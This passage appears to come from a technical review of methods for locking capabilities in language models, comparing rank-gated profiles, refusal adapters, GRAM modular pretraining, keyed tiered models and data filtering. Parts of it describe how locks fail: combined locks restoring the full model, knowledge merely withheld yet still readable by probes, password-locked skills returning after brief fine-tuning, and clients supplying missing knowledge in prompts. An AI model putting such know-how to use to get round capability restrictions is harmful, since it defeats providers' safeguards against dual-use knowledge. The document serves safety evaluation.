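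The guarantee also covers only changes that restrict the model further. Two users can share an account or pass each other's answers along, so that each question goes to whichever user can answer it. Vanagas and colleagues therefore ask that a subject closed to both users stay closed even when each matrix is set to the higher of their two ranks. The biology and cybersecurity profiles lower entirely different matrices, so taking the higher ranks restores the full model. This test is stricter than pooling replies, since two users who exchange text don't obtain the full model. Neither profile's own result can guarantee that the pair will pass it.

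### Why harmless locks can do harm together

Utility has no equivalent guarantee, even if restricting a model never raises its score. This is because a test counts an answer as correct whenever the model's margin, the amount by which it prefers the right answer to the best wrong one, is above zero, however small.

Take a history question with a margin of 1.0 at full rank, and two profiles that each reduce it by 0.6:

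> with either profile: 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the answer is still right
>
> with both profiles: 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the answer is wrong

If every question in a test had this margin, the model would score 100% with either profile alone and 0% with both. The two reductions add up inside the model, but a tester who had recorded only the scores would not see this. Vanagas and colleagues therefore conclude that no formula can limit the combined loss using the separate losses alone.

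They also looked for this in real answers. Qwen3 answered 92 adjacent-subject questions correctly under the biology and chemistry profiles when each was applied alone. With both applied together, it got three of those questions wrong, or about 3%, though with so few questions the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The margins combined roughly linearly, with a slope of 0.66, where exact addition would give 1.

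Three questions illustrate the problem well but are weak evidence that it matters in practice. On the distant subjects, the biology and chemistry profiles lowered the score by 2.9 points each and by 6.0 together, hardly more than the sum. The evidence from SmolLM2 is much stronger. None of its single profiles changed the distant score by more than 1.6 points, yet all three together lowered it by 17.1. A provider that had tested only the single profiles would have seen no sign of this drop in the scores.

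A tester with access to the model's answer probabilities could use margins to predict how locks combine. The tester would record how far each profile reduces the margin on every question, add up the reductions for each question, and count the questions whose margin would turn negative. The prediction would be rough, but it could show which lock sets to test first.

Every combination in the table also exceeds the 1.10 fluency limit. In 24 runs on Qwen3 and four on SmolLM2, no combination of separately chosen profiles stayed within it. A joint search, which looks for one profile that suppresses several subjects at once, did find some that met the limit. This indirectly supports training a single adapter on a whole lock set, since a joint search can account for damage that separate searches cannot detect.

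### Removed or only withheld?

A model can give wrong answers because it no longer works out the right ones or because something near the output stops it from using them. To tell these two causes apart, Vanagas and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from the last layer's state just before the model answers. They train the probe on the search questions and test it on the held-out ones, using five random seeds.

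They compare the fall in the model's own accuracy with the fall in the probe's:

> masking gap = fall in the model's accuracy − fall in the probe's accuracy

If the model's score and the probe's score both fall by 30 points, the gap is zero and the answer seems to be gone from the model. If only the model's score falls, the gap is 30 points and the model still contains the answer but doesn't give it.

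Two controls help interpret the result. In one, the researchers train the probe on shuffled answers to see how well it can score by memorising. In the other, they leave the full-rank model unchanged but scramble its final scores for the four answer letters. This makes the answers useless while leaving the knowledge intact, so the control shows the largest gap that withholding alone could produce.

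On held-out questions, the gap was 13% of that maximum for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity, compared with 11%, 53% and 15% on the search questions. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that, as far as a linear probe can detect, the profiles remove knowledge instead of withholding it.

The biology figures don't support this. The profile lowers held-out accuracy by only 3.8 points, so the gap would be about 3.8 points even if the profile withheld all those answers and removed none. Scrambling the letters lowers the model's accuracy by at least the 40.1 points by which it beats chance, so complete withholding would also register as only about 9% of the maximum. The measured 13% is no lower than that. The small percentage mostly reflects how little the profile suppresses. Dividing the gap by the profile's own fall in accuracy would give a clearer answer, though a noisy one, because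 the fall is so small.

We can learn little from the other two subjects. At full rank, the chemistry probe is right 34.3% of the time, while the model itself scores 47.8%, so the probe misses many of the model's correct answers even before any suppression. The cybersecurity profile suppressed nothing on new questions, which leaves nothing to classify as removed or withheld. The researchers also placed a probe at every layer and found that answers remained readable after the gated layers, through to the last layer.

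The researchers had hoped that a tester could detect withholding by sending queries alone, without access to the model's internals. Before reading the held-out questions, they registered a prediction that suppression caused by withholding would tend to disappear when locks were combined. Across the thirteen profiles, results on the search questions fitted this prediction very well, with a correlation of 0.88 between the masking gap and the suppression lost in combinations. On the held-out questions, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant.

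The researchers report this as a failure. They attribute the first correlation, 0.88 with a p-value of 0.0001, to selection, which had inflated both quantities on the same questions and so made them rise and fall together. That correlation would normally look convincing, and the problem showed up only on the held-out questions.

### How far this applies to refusal adapters

Evidence that suppression survives when rank-gated locks are combined doesn't carry over directly to refusal adapters, so combined adapters need to be tested too. Under rank gating, each added profile can only remove computation, so a combination is necessarily more restricted. But adding a refusal adapter can weaken a lock that worked alone, because clipping limits the adapters' combined strength.

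The argument about utility applies much more widely, because it requires only that a model produce its highest-scoring output. For an adapter, the relevant margin may be how much higher the model scores an answer than the refusal sentence. Two adapters can each narrow that margin without changing any reply on their own, yet cause a refusal when combined. Locket's growing losses on the 70B model are consistent with this, although a poor choice of τ could also explain them.

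Refusal adapters are also more likely to withhold knowledge than to remove it. Rauba and colleagues showed the difference in Pythia-1B, which they had trained to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. When the prompt told the model to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead, its accuracy fell to near chance, yet at ranks of 512 and above a probe could still recover the right answer almost as often as the model normally gave it. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe failed too, but so did the model when given an ordinary prompt. The experiment therefore shows that severe gating destroys a skill, but doesn't show that it can remove one skill and spare the rest.

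A Locket adapter changes the weights, not just the prompt, so it may disturb the model's internal answer more than an instruction does. He et al. don't report a probe test. Their clients see only text, so they couldn't directly use an answer that was readable inside the model. It would matter, though, if someone obtained the weights or found a prompt that bypassed the refusal.

Model size also limits the comparison. Both models in the rank-gating study have 1.7 billion weights, about a quarter as many as Locket's 7B models. Larger models might be easier to lock cleanly. Anthropic reports that GRAM, a method that confines chosen knowledge to separate modules during training, removes capabilities better in larger models, but this is weak evidence about rank gating or refusal adapters.

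Selection bias will differ too, because Vanagas and colleagues searched a vast space of profiles, whereas tuning a Locket lock set means choosing one number. That leaves much less room for luck to inflate the best score. Testers of adapters could measure the bias the same way, by publishing the score on the tuning questions beside the score on questions they had not read.

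## Comparing a lock with a model trained without the capability

The rank-gating experiments tested for removed knowledge in a model that had once learned it, but did not compare that model with one that had never learned it. To see what the absence of a capability looks like, a developer can train a model from scratch on filtered data, for example with all the virology text left out.

Comparing a locked model with its unlocked version shows how far the score has fallen, but not how far it should fall. A model trained without virology text still knows English, some chemistry and the layout of a scientific paper, so it predicts virology text far better than chance. If a locked model scores above that level, the lock has left some of the knowledge in place. A score well below it is also suspicious, because ignorance alone wouldn't produce it. Locket's 0.00 on MMLU, for example, is far below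 the score for guessing, which is a sign that the model is refusing to answer rather than lacking the knowledge.

Filtering is too expensive to use as a lock, because a provider with four capabilities to lock would have to train 16 models to cover every combination. Two groups have tried to get similar results from a single model. Both methods change pretraining, the first round of training, in which a model learns language and most of its knowledge, so a provider can't add them to an existing frozen model. Their tests are still useful for judging refusal adapters.

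### How GRAM keeps knowledge apart

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Before training starts, they add small groups of extra neurons to every MLP layer, one group, or module, for each domain they may later want to remove. The layer then computes

> output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

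where core is the ordinary part of the layer, E₁ is the first module, and m₁ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off.

The training data carry labels, and the label decides which weights learn from each batch:

- On general text, the core always learns. Now and then a random module is on as well, so that the core works with or without it.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, but the core learns only some of the time.

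Most of what is specific to virology should therefore end up in the virology module. To lock virology, the provider sets that module's m to 0. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights (the core) as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main experiment the core still learned from about half of the dual-use batches.

### The compute ratio

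Roland and colleagues score models by their loss on unseen text, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the same number. Loss drops quickly early in training and slowly later on, so a small difference can represent a little training or a great deal. They therefore convert each loss into training time, using a baseline model of the same size trained on all the data:

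> compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach this loss) / (steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss)

To find the number of steps, they measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the step.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, its loss halfway through was 2.50 × 2^0.1, or about 2.68. A model with its virology module off that also has a loss of 2.68 gets a compute ratio of 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5. If α were 0.05, the same two losses would give a ratio of 0.25, so raw differences in loss can't be compared between subjects.

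A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the capability is gone. The loss in this example is only 7% higher, and a model halfway through its training may already be useful.

Roland and colleagues report three averages for each method. The core score is the compute ratio on general text. The retain score averages the ratios for the special domains that a user may access, and the forget score averages those for the domains that should be missing. They give zero as the ideal forget score, but the filtered models aren't close to it on average.

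### Story topics, from four to twenty

The first test used two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a GRAM model of 26 million weights with modules for four of the topics. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them.

GRAM's retain score was 0.95, against 0.96 for filtering. Its core score was 0.94 against 0.96, and its forget score was 0.77 against 0.78. Each score is an average over three training runs, and all three differences are within the margins of error. The averages hide large differences between topics, which can be seen in the compute ratios with all four topics missing.

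| Missing topic | Filtered model | GRAM, all modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |

With bygone eras locked, the model gets 0.90 on those stories. A filtered model, which never trained on them, also gets 0.90, probably because the other topics teach almost everything it needs to predict them. A tester who could compare the locked model only with the unlocked one would wrongly conclude that the lock had nearly failed. The filtered model also helps explain losses on open tasks. GRAM's core score is about six points below the baseline and the filtered model's is about four points below, so at most a small part of GRAM's loss is due to its modules.

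A model that lacks a capability also produces different text from one that refuses to use it. Given the start of a story in which Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM with the alien module on wrote about a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. That story was still fluent, and a reader could not tell from it that a topic was missing. A paying client might prefer Locket's refusal to a confident answer that is off the subject.

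Roland and colleagues then increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. The core score stayed around 0.88 and the retain score between 0.89 and 0.91, while the forget score rose from about 0.65 to 0.74. They attribute the rise to having less text per topic. They report no filtered models for these larger sets, so readers can't tell how much of the rise would also occur in a model that had never seen the topics.

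GRAM's twenty topics are well beyond the eight capabilities in Locket's hardest test, but its requirement is also much looser. Locket has to stop the model from answering at all, whereas a GRAM topic counts as forgotten if the model predicts text about it less well.

### Four specialised domains

A larger model, with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared GRAM with three alternatives:

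- filtering, with five separately trained models;
- low-rank adapters that add a domain to a frozen model trained without it, the reverse of Locket's adapters, which take one away;
- MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted domain as uncertain as possible.

Roland and colleagues also checked whether a missing capability returns after a little more training. They trained each model further on a small, fixed sample of text from the missing domain, kept the version that predicted that domain best, and measured the compute ratio again. If the ratio jumps back towards 1, the model still held the knowledge and the extra training only uncovered it. A filtered model has no such knowledge to uncover, so its small gain measures how much a model learns from the sample itself. They give these averages on their project page.

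| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The last column shows that MaxEnt mostly hid the knowledge, although its forget score alone makes it look at least as thorough as filtering. GRAM does far better, but its score rises by nine points, compared with five for filtering, and the difference is larger than the margins of error. GRAM's core may have retained some of the knowledge from the text it learned from.

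GRAM's higher retain score is a less convincing advantage over filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that training on all four domains helps with each of them. But they sampled GRAM's specialised text at three or four times its normal share, which could explain the gain by itself.

The average forget score again combines very different scores across domains. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from the general code, but they don't describe removing virology or cybersecurity from the general web text. Even the filtered models' training data may therefore have included a good deal about computer security. These models show what a model is like without one collection of specialist papers, rather than without any training on the subject.

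Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. They report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text for their largest models. If that measures the same thing as a compute ratio, the ratio would be about 0.00014. The subjects and methods differ, but the gap suggests that models "trained without the capability" can vary greatly depending on how thorough the filter is.

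Missing labels also make the filtered model a weaker reference. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and treated the unlabelled text as general, the filtered model's forget score was 0.85. GRAM's was 0.60 because its modules were on for unlabelled text and absorbed much of the specialist knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can withstand noisy labels with enough pretraining compute.

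### Combining modules and adding size

The 800M tests cover six of the 16 combinations: all modules off, each module on by itself, and all four on. Going from one module to four lowered GRAM's virology score from 0.99 to 0.95 and its core score from 0.96 to 0.90. The same change lowered the adapters' scores more, from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on core. Merging can therefore do harm even when adapters add skills instead of refusals. Roland and colleagues added the adapters' corrections together and mention no limit on their strength like Locket's clipping.

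They also trained models at seven sizes, keeping virology and removing the other three domains.

| Model size | Forget, filtering | Forget, GRAM | After further training, filtering | After further training, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800M | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM's results are close to those of filtering at every size, although the 5B results come from single runs. Part of the apparent gain in resistance in the last two columns arises because the sample for further training stayed at about half a million tokens while the models' original training data grew. The sample was roughly 22% as much text as the 50M baseline had for each domain, but only 0.2% as much as the 5B baseline had. At 50M, even the filtered model overtook the baseline, so the test was of little use for distinguishing hidden knowledge from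 new learning.

The forget scores are also relative, and Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. Computing is usually estimated to grow with model size times the amount of training text. By that estimate, 42% of the 5B baseline's training takes about 6,500 times as much computing as 67% of the 50M baseline's. A provider worried about a dangerous skill needs to know what the model can do, and a falling compute ratio doesn't establish that.

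### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues built their Tiered Language Models for developers who publish their weights. The published model runs normally in its public configuration. A secret key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons in different layers, and swapping each pair gives a second, keyed configuration with extra capabilities. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

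Swapping weights doesn't work on a model that has already been trained. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its MMLU accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 50.8%, losing about half its margin over guessing. They therefore train both configurations together from the start. They update the movable weights using only the keyed configuration's predictions, so the public configuration learns to depend on the other weights. They then freeze those other weights and train the movable ones on private data, with a KL term that keeps the public configuration close to its earlier behaviour.

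They tested three kinds of private capability.

Training a 650M model in its keyed configuration on four billion tokens of Spanish steadily lowered that configuration's loss on Spanish. The public configuration's loss didn't improve on Spanish or get worse on English. The public configuration before this training serves as the reference for a model that hasn't learned the private data.

The keyed configuration's win rate on a standard set of instruction-following requests rose from about 50% to over 85% after training on examples of instructions and answers, with another model as the judge. The public configuration's win rate fell to about 15%. The two final rates add up to about 100%, as they would if the judge had compared the configurations with each other. If so, the 15% shows only that the public configuration usually lost to the keyed one, which could happen even if it hadn't got worse.

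A 180M-parameter model memorised the ages, professions, hobbies and salaries of 400 invented people. The keyed configuration recalled all of these facts, and the public configuration recalled none. A model trained without the biographies would also score about zero, so the public configuration's task score matches this reference.

El Feghali and colleagues also used the biographies to test recovery. They trained the public configuration further on half of them and asked about the other half. They did the same with an ordinary model and with a tiered model that had never been trained on any biographies. All three learned the first half at similar rates and scored zero on the second, so the hidden facts gave the first model no advantage. The comparison is well designed, but isolated facts are an easy case for a lock. Learning one person's salary doesn't help a model infer another's, whereas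 training on a few examples of a skill can bring back the whole skill, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with password-locked models. El Feghali and colleagues didn't repeat the test with Spanish or instruction following.

Their design also allows fewer combinations of capabilities. In a trial with German, Turkish and Spanish, each higher tier included all the lower ones, so three keys gave four access levels instead of the eight possible. That suits security clearances better than selling capabilities separately.

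### Claims and costs

| Design | Works on a finished model? | What the tests support | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | No | The model never learned from the text that the filter caught | One full training run per combination |
| GRAM | No | Close to filtering at predicting text, in the combinations tested | One run, with about the same computing as an ordinary model |
| Tiered Language Models | No | The public configuration doesn't gain what the keyed one learns | About 5% more computing per step, and 6% more steps |
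| Refusal adapters | Yes | The model refuses test requests, but the capability stays in the base weights | 100 short steps per capability |

El Feghali and colleagues get the 5% figure by training the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps. They tried this on 180M models, and Spanish still separated cleanly. In their main runs they trained it at every step, which roughly doubles the training compute.

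GRAM and Tiered Language Models support stronger claims than refusal adapters about what a model without access has learned, but weaker ones about what a client can do with that model. Roland and colleagues measured only text prediction. They don't know whether later training as a chatbot would preserve the separation, and Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to any production model.

A client can also supply the knowledge that a model lacks. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can work out missing knowledge or take it from the prompt. One reply argued that it would, because the provider can monitor prompts and because supplying the knowledge takes extra computing. A refusal adapter might work better here, since it could still refuse a mathematics problem when the client pastes in a textbook chapter. A provider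 could also use both methods. Rathi and Radford report that developers can still align a filtered model on the missing subject, which suggests that they could teach it to refuse politely instead of making something up.

### Measurements that would work on refusal adapters

Loss on held-out text is the easiest measure to reuse. A tester with the weights can measure it on physics papers, legal documents or French news, with and without the adapter, and may detect damage too small to change a score on a few hundred questions. Converting the result into a compute ratio requires the loss curve from the base model's training, which the company that trained the model can produce but a tester who downloaded it usually can't.

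Loss on the locked capability can show that a model still has a skill even when it refuses to use it. If the tester gives the model the first half of a correct solution and it predicts the second half as well as it did before the lock, the skill is intact.

The recovery test matters less for Locket's intended clients, who can't train the model. It matters more if the provider also sells fine-tuning, because a client's own training might weaken the refusal. The tester should give the same extra training to a model that never had the capability. Without that control, a rising score could reflect new learning rather than recovery of the locked capability.

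Training a filtered 7B model to check an adapter would take far more compute than training the adapter. A tester could use invented facts instead, by teaching a copy of the model 400 made-up biographies, freezing it, training an adapter to refuse questions about them, and then asking four-option questions in many different wordings. A model that wasn't trained on the biographies would get about 25% right. If the locked model refuses some questions but gets clearly more than 25% of the rest right, the lock isn't fully blocking what the model learned from the biographies.

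Small filtered models could also help test the explanation by He and colleagues that overlap between subjects causes some of Locket's losses. A developer could train two small models, one with mathematical text and one without, and compare their scores on physics and economics. If the model trained without mathematical text does no worse on those subjects, a mathematics lock that lowers scores on them does avoidable damage.
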